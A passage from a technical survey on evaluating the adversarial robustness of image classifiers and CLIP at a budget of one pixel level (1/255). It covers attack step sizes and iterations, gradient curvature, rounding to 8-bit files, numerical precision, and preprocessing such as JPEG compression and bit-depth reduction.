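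These calculations also assume that the score is close to linear within the ball, which is safest to assume when the ball is small. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared a network's actual scores on handwritten digits with the linear prediction and found excellent agreement at small ε. The linear theory best predicted the size of the change an image needed when that change was smallest. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 1.3 levels, the input-dimension paper found an almost one-to-one relation between a network's average gradient size and its vulnerability to PGD. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found many borders between linear regions, which is compatible with these results provided that the slope changes little at most of the borders.

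*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation of adversarial examples as generally accepted but proposed an alternative based on the tilt of the decision boundary. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) relates vulnerability to the gap between the number of input values and the smaller number of dimensions in which the data vary. The one-level test doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because a wrong label on an unchanged scene is an error whatever caused it.

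### The customary budgets

Most work on robustness allows changes of more than one level. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which Mądry and colleagues used, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Papers don't have to follow these conventions. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) uses 8/255 by default for CIFAR-10, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and medical images. Studies of transfer between models often allow 16/255, since an attacker who can't read the target model's gradients needs a stronger change.

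| Budget | Share of pixel range | Options per value | Largest L2 distance, 224 by 224 colour image | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 3 | 1.52 | CLIP |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 5 | 3.04 | CLIP, stronger setting |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 9 | 6.09 | ImageNet classifiers; CLIP, high setting |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 17 | 12.17 | CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 33 | 24.34 | Transfer studies |

Much of the recent work at 1/255 concerns CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. It can therefore sort images into classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

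The choice of 1/255 is partly a convention. TeCoA, an early method for making CLIP more robust, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarial images, and later papers adopted its budget of 1/255 to compare results. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) takes its "light" setting of 1/255 from TeCoA and a stronger setting of 2/255 from FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP without labels. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) test at 1/255 and treat 4/255 as a high budget.

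Defenders also have practical reasons to keep the budget small. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say the attacker has the advantage of knowing the classes in the task at hand, while the defender must set the model's weights without knowing which tasks it will face. Defensive fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Xing and colleagues found that fine-tuning with TeCoA lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy from 61.5% to 40.3% at 1/255, and to 35.6% at 4/255. A developer who wants to keep CLIP useful across many tasks has good reason to start with the smallest budget, especially as undefended CLIP already fails at that level.

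Some recent CLIP work tests larger budgets. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) uses 4/255, with PGD steps of one level. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests its defence at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, which is more informative than testing at any one of them.

### Objections to the test

Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within ε. They can fool a face recognition system by wearing printed spectacle frames, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Kurakin and colleagues contrast this attack with their own. An attacker who shows a printed picture to a camera can't control individual levels at all.

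The budget is a limit on the tester, not a prediction of what attackers will do. Since a larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, a model that fails at one level also fails at every larger L∞ budget against an attacker with the same access. This failure does not by itself imply that an attack using spectacle frames would work, because the wearer can't change the other pixels. It is also little evidence of the risk to a particular product, which depends on whether outsiders can submit image files and obtain gradients.

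Passing at 1/255 is weaker evidence than failing, and critics are right that it guarantees nothing at 4/255. Robust accuracy at 1/255 sets an upper limit on robust accuracy at 4/255, but no lower limit. In tests by Xing and colleagues, CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA at 1/255 dropped from 26.5% at that budget to 6.5% at 4/255, while CLIP fine-tuned with FARE at 1/255 dropped from 20.0% to 1.5%. The TeCoA model's robust accuracy was about a third higher than the FARE model's at 1/255, but more than four times as high at 4/255. The remedy is to report results at several budgets, as *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends.

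A good result at a large budget can also be misleading if the attack is weak. Teymourian and colleagues examined a network trained against single steps of a fixed size, 8/255. When they varied the FGSM test budget, accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but remained unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes, but not all smaller ones. Accuracy was therefore high at 6/255 because FGSM failed to find the damaging images. Testing at small budgets helps to expose this failure.

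Another complaint is that if every attack brings an undefended model's accuracy close to zero, the results can't show which attack is best. This is a real problem for CLIP. Ten-step PGD at 1/255 left an average accuracy of 2.7% in tests by Xing and colleagues, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, left 0.09% in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024). Even if the two set-ups were identical, the attacks would differ by less than three percentage points.

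Raising the budget makes attacks even harder to compare. *Robust CLIP* (2024), the paper that introduced FARE, reports that undefended CLIP "breaks completely" at 2/255 and 4/255. Among whole-level budgets, 1/255 leaves the most room for differences between attacks to appear, though how much depends on the dataset. In tests by Xing and colleagues, undefended CLIP kept 14.7% accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, and none on a dataset of aircraft. Someone who wants to rank attacks can use a defended model or compare how many gradient computations each attack needs to change the label.

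Finally, the same ε allows a larger L2 change at higher resolution. With a budget of one level, an attacker can move a 224 by 224 image seven times as far in L2 distance as a 32 by 32 image, so equal robust accuracy at the two sizes doesn't mean equal sensitivity. Comparisons between models should keep the resolution fixed, or at least state it.

This doesn't make ε = 1/255 a poor standard for any single model. The input-dimension paper points out that a fixed change per pixel value keeps the average ratio of picture to noise the same at every image size, and so may correspond to a constant threshold for human vision. If larger images make the classifier easier to fool but people notice no more than before, the classifier has a weakness. Shrinking the images isn't an obvious fix, because in the same paper's experiments on 12 broad classes of ImageNet photographs, adversarial training gave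 a better balance of accuracy and robustness at the original 256 by 256 pixels than at reduced sizes.

Resizing can also hide a difference in what the attacker controls. Many versions of CLIP take 224 by 224 images, so evaluators must first enlarge the 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker who alters the small picture can change 3,072 values, while one who alters the enlarged picture can change 150,528 and may produce an image that no 32 by 32 file would yield when enlarged. Both are attacks on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, but the second gives the attacker much more freedom.

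## Step size, iterations and random start when the budget is one level

Most settings for iterative attacks come from experiments at budgets of 8/255 or more, where a pixel value can move several steps in each direction. At ε = 1/255 it can move only one level each way, so lowering the budget without changing the other settings may produce a different attack from the one intended.

### What each recipe becomes

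At this budget, the 2016 rule for BIM gives 1.25 iterations of one level each. The smallest budget Kurakin and colleagues used was two levels. Rounding down leaves a single step from the original image, equal to the whole budget, which is FGSM. The Torchattacks version of the rule also reduces to FGSM, because clipping cuts its two-level step to one level. Rounding up adds a second step, in which a pixel value whose gradient has changed sign returns to its original value but can't move past it.

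Adding a random start to the one-step version makes it weaker. Suppose the loss is linear, and each value starts at a random point within one level of its original, then moves one level in the direction that increases the loss. Values that started on that side of the original reach the edge of the ball, but the others end up half a level short on average, so the expected gain in loss is only 75% of FGSM's.

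The Torchattacks defaults of ten steps of 2/255 have the opposite problem. A value anywhere in the ball that moves two levels lands on the edge or beyond it, and clipping then puts it exactly on the edge. After every iteration the image therefore sits at a corner of the L∞ ball, with nearly every value a full level from its original. The update reduces to

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g), with g computed at the previous corner

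When the attack starts from the original image, its first step is the same as FGSM. With a random start, the first step erases the noise, so the noise affects only the first gradient.

Overshooting isn't a mistake in itself. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), which attacks software that scores how alike two pictures look, notes that PGD steps are often large enough to pass ε before the projection. A fixed step is also common outside software defaults. *Make Some Noise* (2022), a study of low-compute adversarial training, kept the step size of its ten-step PGD at 2/255 while it varied the budget. At a budget of one level, however, the overshoot affects every value in every iteration, so the attack can't reach any point inside the ball after it starts.

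With α = ε/T and ten iterations, each step is a tenth of a level and the path never leaves the ball. However, if a value has reached one edge and its gradient then changes sign, it needs 2ε/α = 20 steps to reach the other edge, twice as many as the attack takes in total.

| Recipe at ε = 1 level | Step, in levels | Iterations | Steps to cross the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 2016 rule | 1 | 1 or 2, after rounding | 2 |
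| Torchattacks, BIM and PGD | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| I-FGSM, α = ε/T | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Foolbox, BIM | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Foolbox, PGD | 0.033 | 40 | 60 |
| PGD with the CIFAR-10 ratio, α = ε/4 | 0.25 | 7 or 20 | 8 |

Only the Torchattacks settings, Foolbox's BIM, the 20-step PGD and, if the user rounds up, the 2016 rule provide enough iterations for a full crossing.

### An example with two pixel values

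Whether any of this matters depends on how often gradients change sign inside so small a ball. The following example, with invented numbers, has just two pixel values. Changing them by δ1 and δ2 levels raises the loss by

L = δ1 + 0.44·δ2 − 0.8·δ1·δ2

The slope for the first value is 1 − 0.8·δ2, which is positive everywhere in the ball. The slope for the second is 0.44 − 0.8·δ1, so raising the second value helps the attack at the original image but hurts it once δ1 exceeds 0.55, or about half a level.

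| Attack | Path of (δ1, δ2) | Final L |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 0.64 |
| BIM, α = 1, three steps | (0, 0) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (1, −1) | 1.36 |
| BIM, α = 2, two steps | (0, 0) → (1, 1) → (1, −1) | 1.36 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps of 0.1 | (0, 0) → … → (0.6, 0.6) → … → (1.0, 0.2) | 0.928 |
| PGD, α = 0.25, four steps | (0.4, −0.6) → (0.65, −0.35) → (0.9, −0.6) → (1, −0.85) → (1, −1) | 1.36 |

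The maximum of L in the ball is 1.36. FGSM's linear approximation predicts a gain of 1.44, but the actual gain is less than half of that. BIM with α = 1 passes through (1, 0), where L is 1.00. Under the 2016 rule, it would therefore stop at L = 0.64 if the user rounds the number of iterations down and at L = 1.00 if they round it up.

A shorter single step would hardly help. Teymourian and colleagues derive the best length for a sign step when the loss is quadratic:

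α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

Here p is the sign of the first gradient g, g′ is the gradient after a trial step, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g, and α₀ is a constant. The result is also capped at a maximum step. In this example, a trial step of one level gives p·g′ = 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16 and ‖g‖₁ = 1.44. If α₀ is the length of the trial step, α* is 0.9 levels. L is 0.648 at (0.9, 0.9) and 0.64 at (1, 1). FGSM does worse here because it moves the second value in the wrong direction, which only a second gradient can reveal.

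I-FGSM raises the second value for six steps before the gradient changes sign, which leaves only four steps to lower it. Twelve more steps of the same size would take it to (1, −1). It falls short because it stops after a total distance of one level, not because the individual steps are small.

With enough steps, any attack in the table would reach the best corner, as PGD does from its random start. The first value rises from any starting point, and the second then falls. This particular random start helps only because it already puts the second value on the correct side.

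Without the term −0.8·δ1·δ2, the loss would be linear, the gradient signs would never change, and every attack in the table would head for (1, 1), where the gain would be 1.44. PGD would need seven steps from its starting point instead of four. Recomputing the gradient is worthwhile only if the gradient has changed, so iterations exploit curvature, meaning any change of slope within the ball.

Curvature matters more as ε grows, because the linear part of the gain grows with ε and the quadratic part with ε². If the budget in the example were half a level, δ1 could never pass 0.55 and FGSM would find the best corner. At a budget of two levels, FGSM would end at (2, 2) with L = −0.32, which is worse than leaving the image unchanged, while the best corner, (2, −2), has L = 4.32. BIM with steps of one level reaches that corner in four iterations, but with steps of two levels it alternates between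 (0, 0) and (2, 2) indefinitely. Long steps therefore reach the best corner fastest at a budget of one level but never reach it at two, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which case applies.

### One step against many, by budget

Kurakin and colleagues measured this on Inception v3, though not at 1/255. The table gives accuracy under attack for ordinarily trained networks and for one they trained on one-step adversarial images. The networks come from separate training runs, and their clean accuracy is between 76.8% and 78.4%.

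| Network and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one step towards least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary, iterative, towards least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary, BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Trained on one-step images, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
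| Trained on one-step images, iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

For the attack that targets the least likely class, extra steps lower the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.5 points at 2/255 and 28.8 points at 16/255. This is consistent with a loss that is close to linear near the image and less so farther away.

But the comparison overstates the pattern, because the number of iterations also rises with the budget. The 2016 rule gives 20 iterations at 16/255 but only 2.5 at 2/255, where crossing the ball takes four. The gap at 2/255 is probably narrow partly because the attack stopped early, and a longer run could well have left less than 23.3%.

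In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked three ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on three random sets of 5,000 images. At ε = 0.01, about 2.6 levels, accuracy was between 3.4% and 7.8% under FGSM and between 0% and 0.7% under PGD. The gap in percentage points is small because FGSM had already fooled the networks on most images, but PGD fooled them on nearly all of the rest.

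The same paper also includes a set of images that leaves more room for FGSM and PGD to differ. Pestana and colleagues collected 15,554 photographs that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 still classified correctly after PGD at ε = 0.01. They did not use VGG-16 to select the images. On one sample of these photographs, VGG-16 kept 83.6% accuracy under FGSM and 54.1% under PGD at about 2.6 levels. At about 10 levels, it kept 79.2% and 10.9%. The gap again widens with the budget, but it is already 29.5 points at the smallest budget. These images are unusually robust, so the figures don't describe typical photographs, but they show that one step isn't always enough at a small budget.

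Networks trained against one-step attacks show the risk of testing with a single step more clearly. At 2/255, the network in the table has 73.5% accuracy under the one-step attack, close to its clean accuracy, but 29.1% under the iterative attack. A tester who used only one step because the ball is tiny would have reported that the network was robust.

FGSM results can be even more misleading than this. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images, it correctly classified 86.2% of FGSM images at 2/255 but only 76.6% of clean ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the network had learned to infer the label from the simple pattern the step leaves. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are less predictable.

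### Why BIM stalled near 26%

BIM does surprisingly badly in the table. Accuracy under it falls only from 31.4% to 25.9% as the budget grows eightfold, while the targeted version brings accuracy down to 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues also saw BIM stop improving once the budget reached about 48 levels. They don't explain either result.

One possible cause is a vanishing gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class i is p_i − y_i. If the network gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1, all these derivatives are zero, so the sign is zero and no pixel changes at any budget. The targeted attack doesn't have this problem, because the derivative for the least likely class starts near −1.

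The top-5 figures fit this account. At 16/255, the true class was among the five most probable for 28.8% of images and ranked first for 25.9%. BIM seems to have either pushed the true class far down the list or left it at the top. But Inception v3 is normally trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence and so counts against this explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

Whatever made accuracy level off, it doesn't apply to untargeted iterative attacks in general, since PGD left the three networks of Pestana and colleagues with less than 1% accuracy. When accuracy levels off well above zero on an undefended network, the attack is the first thing to suspect.

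### How much the gradient changes between steps

Accuracy shows curvature only indirectly. A more direct measure is the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after a step, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Teymourian and colleagues prove that for a short step α in direction v,

1 − cosine similarity ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. The misalignment grows with the square of the step. If the approximation held at both sizes, a step of one level would cause 1/64 of the misalignment that a step of eight levels does. This is the best theoretical reason to expect FGSM and PGD to agree more closely at 1/255, although it assumes a smooth loss, and networks with abrupt changes of slope fit it less well.

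Measurements suggest that ordinary networks are far from linear along the path of an attack. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured how much the gradients at each layer of a ResNet-18 changed from one iteration to the next on CIFAR-10. In the last of the 18 layers they list, the relative change in the ordinary network was 77% at the start of the run and 74% at the end, compared with 27% and 20% in an adversarially trained network.

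If two gradients have equal length and normally distributed entries, a relative change of 74% means an angle of about 43 degrees between them, and about 24% of the entries change sign. A change of 20% means an angle of about 11 degrees, and about 6% of the entries change sign. This conversion is rough. The measurements are also for layers inside the network, not the image itself, and their budget is not stated.

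Late in the run, activations (the outputs of each layer) changed by less than 10% per iteration in the ordinary network and less than 1% in the robust one. This supports Hou and colleagues' conclusion that activations stabilize after a few iterations, so recomputing them every time is wasteful. They conclude the same about gradients, but this seems doubtful for the ordinary network, where gradients were still changing by more than 40% in 11 of the 18 layers. Because the attack depends on the gradients, the activations are a poor guide to when it has converged.

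Their other experiment bears more directly on small budgets. They built a version of PGD that skips recomputing layers whose inputs have barely changed, and ran it at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. As they cut computation, the attack weakened more slowly at smaller budgets. This agrees with the theory, though they again tested no budget below 2/255.

Adversarial training usually makes the gradient steadier, but not always. Teymourian and colleagues tested a training method that shortens its steps when it detects curvature. On CIFAR-10 it almost always used the longest available step, 16/255, which suggests a nearly linear loss. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, it kept readjusting the step size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, which would be about 26 and 51 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At the first PGD step, the average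 cosine similarity was 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the one trained at 0.2. In the second network, it rose in later iterations. The paper concludes that a network can be strongly robust without steady gradients. A tester therefore can't assume that a defended model needs fewer steps than an undefended one.

### Settings for a test at 1/255

The settings below follow from the arithmetic in this section and not from a published standard.

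| Setting | Value at ε = 1/255 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.25 levels (0.00098 on a 0 to 1 scale) | Small enough to stop between corners |
| Iterations | 20, then 100 as a check | A full crossing takes 8 |
| Starting points | The original image and 5 random points | Covers both BIM and PGD |
| Result of each run | Any wrongly classified image along the way, otherwise the one with the highest loss | Later steps can undo earlier gains |

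The step size has the same ratio to the budget that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. It leaves fractional pixel values, so a second run with α = 1 from the original image is worth adding, since it is fast and produces only whole levels.

Six runs of 20 steps take up to 120 gradients per image, and Hou and colleagues estimate that 20 to 100 PGD steps require roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying an image once. Testing a weak model takes much less in practice, because the tester can drop each image as soon as one run fools the network. Undefended CLIP still classifies so few images correctly after one run at 1/255 that the restarts add almost no computation.

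A tester can check convergence by rerunning the attack with 100 steps, then with half the step size and twice as many iterations, and counting how many surviving images now fail. On a test set of 1,000 images, two or three new failures lower robust accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, which is tolerable for most purposes, but twenty would mean the original run was too short.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives an example of such checks, although its networks were trained at budgets of 0.4 and 0.5. PGD always left lower accuracy than FGSM, accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, and neither a random start nor 2,000 steps changed the result much. If FGSM leaves lower accuracy than PGD at 1/255, or accuracy is higher at 2/255 than at 1/255, something is wrong with the attack.

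Comparing models may take fewer steps than measuring the accuracy of each one. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested two defences at budgets between about 1.3 and 5.1 levels, and found that their advantage over the best undefended model was about the same with 5 PGD steps as with 20, and with a step size of ε/3 as with ε/12. The accuracy of each model could still have fallen, because this result covers only the difference between models.

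More steps don't help an attack whose gradient has vanished, because every rerun stalls at the same place and looks converged. The tester should therefore count the images whose gradient is exactly zero, and try a targeted attack on the images the model still classifies correctly. AutoAttack is another cross-check that works at this scale. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) ran it at a quarter of a level, half a level and one level. The two smaller budgets are also useful when a model has almost no accuracy left at 1/255.

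## Rounding, file formats and numerical precision

An attack runs on an array of floating-point numbers, which can hold a pixel value of 120.25, but most image files can't store that value. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) lists JPEG, PNG and BMP as formats that store whole numbers, and TIFF, OpenEXR and some camera RAW files as ones that can store fractions. An altered image that fools a classifier in memory may therefore stop fooling it once someone saves and reloads the image. The risk is greatest at ε = 1/255, where every fractional change is smaller than the smallest change an 8-bit file can hold.

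### Ten pixel values, saved and reloaded

The table shows ten made-up changes from a PGD run at a budget of one level. Saving multiplies each value by 255 and rounds it to the nearest whole number, and reloading divides it by 255. The last column shows what happens if the software truncates (drops the decimals) instead of rounding.

| Original | Value in memory | Change in memory | Saved value | Change after reloading | Change after truncation |
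|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 121.00 | +1.00 | 121 | +1 | +1 |
| 64 | 63.00 | −1.00 | 63 | −1 | −1 |
| 201 | 201.75 | +0.75 | 202 | +1 | 0 |
| 33 | 32.25 | −0.75 | 32 | −1 | −1 |
| 87 | 87.60 | +0.60 | 88 | +1 | 0 |
| 150 | 149.60 | −0.40 | 150 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 12.40 | +0.40 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 240 | 239.75 | −0.25 | 240 | 0 | −1 |
| 178 | 178.25 | +0.25 | 178 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 98.90 | −0.10 | 99 | 0 | −1 |

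Changes smaller than half a level round to zero, and larger ones become a full level. Rounding never pushes a change over the budget, because the nearest whole number to a change between −1 and +1 is −1, 0 or +1. The total movement falls only from 5.5 levels to 5, because the three changes that grew offset most of the loss from the other five.

The effect of rounding depends on how far an attack has moved each pixel value. FGSM and the Torchattacks defaults move nearly every value by a full level, so rounding removes almost none of the perturbation. If an attack stops at the first wrong label after a single quarter-level step, rounding restores the original image. A tester who keeps the first image that fools the network should therefore round each candidate before counting it as a success.

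Truncation erases fractional increases and turns fractional decreases into full-level decreases. It can also erase a full-level increase, because arithmetic on the 0 to 1 scale sometimes leaves a value that should be 121 at 120.99999, which truncates to 120.

### Repairing a rounded image

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) noted that earlier work had largely ignored rounding, which rarely mattered for FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 26 levels. Carlini and Wagner's own attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, so its result lies just past the decision boundary, and rounding can push it back. They optimized with fractional values, then rounded the result. If rounding broke the attack, they ran a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time by whole levels. This search never failed in their experiments,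 and they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on the rounded image.

Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, in what they call an extreme example. Taken literally, this is stricter than a budget of one level, because flipping the last bit can only raise an even value and only lower an odd one. About half the moves that a sign step would make are therefore unavailable.

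Zhu and colleagues compute the gradient once more at the finished image, then round each fractional value up if the gradient is positive and down if it is negative. If the signs had not changed since the attack, all eight fractional changes in the table would become full levels in a direction that helps the attack. The table below gives success rates for an Inception v3 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

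| Attack | Ordinary rounding | Truncation | Gradient-guided rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 97.2% | 95.6% | 100% |
| PGD | 98.2% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 24.1% | 88.6% | 99.2% |

The budget for I-FGSM and PGD was 0.3, about 76 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so their high rates are weak evidence for what happens at a budget of one level. The last row is more informative because that attack makes small changes. Truncation probably did less harm there because it enlarged half of the tiny changes instead of erasing them all.

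Gradient-guided rounding stays within a budget of one level. If it fails, Zhu and colleagues add or subtract a further level at the 20% of values that matter most. This could move some values two levels from the original, so at ε = 1/255 a tester would have to clip the result again.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, observe that rounding harms attacks on very vulnerable networks, such as ResNet-18, because the changes these networks require are so weak. They choose whole-level changes ℓ_i that minimise

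Σ [ w_i(ℓ_i) + λ·g_i·ℓ_i ]

Here w_i is the penalty for a change, based on how easily software that looks for hidden messages would detect it, and g_i is the gradient of log p_true − log p_wrong. As in the derivation of FGSM, the attacker can choose each ℓ_i separately. A larger λ puts more weight on fooling the network. Bonnet and colleagues search for the smallest λ that still fools the network, and run the network on each candidate because the linear approximation is crude.

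### What the restriction to whole levels costs

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) ran the same attacks with and without rounding on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with Inception v3. The table gives their results for 100 gradient computations per image. DDN is an attack that rounds after every iteration. Boundary projection, their own method, moves along the decision boundary to look for a smaller change. Their version of PGD limits the L2 norm.

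| Attack | Success, fractional | Success, rounded | Mean L2, fractional | Mean L2, rounded | Success within L2 of 1, fractional | Success within L2 of 1, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 4.90 | 0% | 0% |
| PGD (L2) | 95% | 100% | 1.11 | 1.85 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 1.37 | 1.70 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 100% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 99% | 97% |
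| Boundary projection | 100% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |

Rounding can weaken I-FGSM and PGD without lowering their overall success rates, because Zhang and colleagues tried several budgets for each attack and counted an image as a success if any of them worked. A larger budget could therefore make up for the damage. With the L2 distance capped at 1, rounding reduces PGD's success from 61% to zero. Changing every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by one level gives an L2 distance of 2.03. The I-FGSM images changed by more than that on average, so they don't show how rounding affects I-FGSM at 1/255.

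The timing of the rounding also matters. When Zhang and colleagues rounded only at the end, boundary projection needed a mean L2 distance of 1.43. Rounding after every iteration reduced this to 0.32, because later iterations could correct for its effects. Adjusting the step length to allow for rounding reduced it further to 0.28.

Rounding after every iteration can ruin a sign attack with small steps. If α is a quarter of a level and the attacker starts from the original image, rounding undoes every step and the image never changes. Zhang and colleagues describe the same failure in their own setting, where rounding usually erases an update with an L2 length below 0.1. The attacker can avoid this by taking whole-level steps, or by keeping the fractional array and testing a rounded copy after each step.

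### Applying the budget on the wrong scale

Many networks take inputs on a scale other than 0 to 1. Bonnet and colleagues describe some that rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, and others that subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. In the usual ImageNet normalisation, the standard deviations are about 0.225. If the attack changes the array after either kind of rescaling, ε = 1/255 no longer corresponds to one 8-bit pixel level.

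| Scale of the array | One level equals | ε = 1/255 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.004 levels |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 1 level |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.5 levels |
| ImageNet normalisation | about 0.0174 | about 0.225 levels |

In the last case, every change rounds to zero, so the saved file is identical to the original. A tester who never saves the image may not notice, and will report robust accuracy at "1/255" when the budget actually used was less than a quarter of that. On the −1 to 1 scale, the change is exactly half a level, so the result depends on how the software rounds ties. Many libraries round to the nearest even number, which turns 100.5 into 100 but 101.5 into 102.

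Clipping to the valid range can also cause errors if it is applied to normalised values. These run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so clipping them to between 0 and 1 cuts off most of the range. In the red channel, everything darker than level 124 becomes 124 and everything brighter than 182 becomes 182. The classifier will then make mistakes because of the clipping, not the gradient.

The tester can avoid both errors by making normalisation the first layer of the network and running the attack on values from 0 to 1. As a final check, the tester can reload the file and subtract the original using signed integers, because 120 − 121 wraps round to 255 in unsigned 8-bit integers. The largest absolute difference should be 1.

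### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers often run large networks in 16-bit number formats to save time and memory. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, which is almost exactly one level. A quarter-level step is less than half that gap, so the sum rounds back to its starting value every time the attack repeats the step. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the spacing is 1/512, and the same step is just large enough to round up to half a level. The attack therefore doesn't change bright pixels and moves some darker ones twice as far as intended. Whole-level steps are large enough to avoid both problems.

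Between 0.5 and 1, float16 values are 2^−11 apart, or about an eighth of a level. This spacing is fine enough for quarter-level steps but too coarse for Foolbox's default PGD step, which is a thirtieth of a level at this budget. The simplest precaution is to keep the image in 32-bit format, where the spacing is 2^−24, and run only the network at lower precision.

### Bit-depth reduction, resizing and JPEG

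A change of one whole level survives in a lossless file such as a PNG, but many systems process an image further before classifying it, for example by reducing its bit depth. Reducing an image from 8 bits to 5 by setting the last three binary digits of each value to zero leaves only multiples of 8. Raising a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, because both become 96, but raising a value from 103 to 104 changes the result from 96 to 104.

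If pixel values are spread evenly, one in eight one-level changes survives rounding to steps of eight levels, and each survivor becomes a change of eight levels. The average change is still one level, so the attack would have about the same effect on a linear score as before. Fractional changes don't survive in this way when an image is saved as an 8-bit file, because every original value sits in the middle of its rounding interval.

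Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, call bit-depth reduction an effective defence, citing *Feature Squeezing*. If so, the protection must come from the network's nonlinearity, since the attacker computes the gradient at an image the classifier never receives. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) adds random noise before the reduction, so whether a value near the edge of an interval is rounded up or down depends partly on chance.

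Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. Halving an image by averaging blocks of four pixels keeps a one-level change in full if all four values moved the same way, and cancels it if two rose and two fell. With random signs, the change is kept in full in one block in eight and cancelled in three in eight. A common ImageNet routine resizes images to 256 pixels on the shorter side and then crops the central 224 by 224. If someone saves an attacked 224 by 224 image and passes it through this routine, the network receives an interpolated version of the perturbation with its edges cut off.

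JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block to 64 frequency coefficients, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a quantisation step. *Feature Distillation* (2018) gives the ideal condition for removing a perturbation as a coefficient smaller than the step. If the signs are random, a one-level change typically has coefficients of about 1 or less, while the standard brightness steps at quality 75 run from 5 to 61. A small coefficient can still change the rounded value if the original coefficient was close to a rounding boundary. In most photographs the high-frequency coefficients are near zero, far from any boundary, so rounding removes small additions there. This fits *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which attributes JPEG's successes to the rounding of high frequencies.

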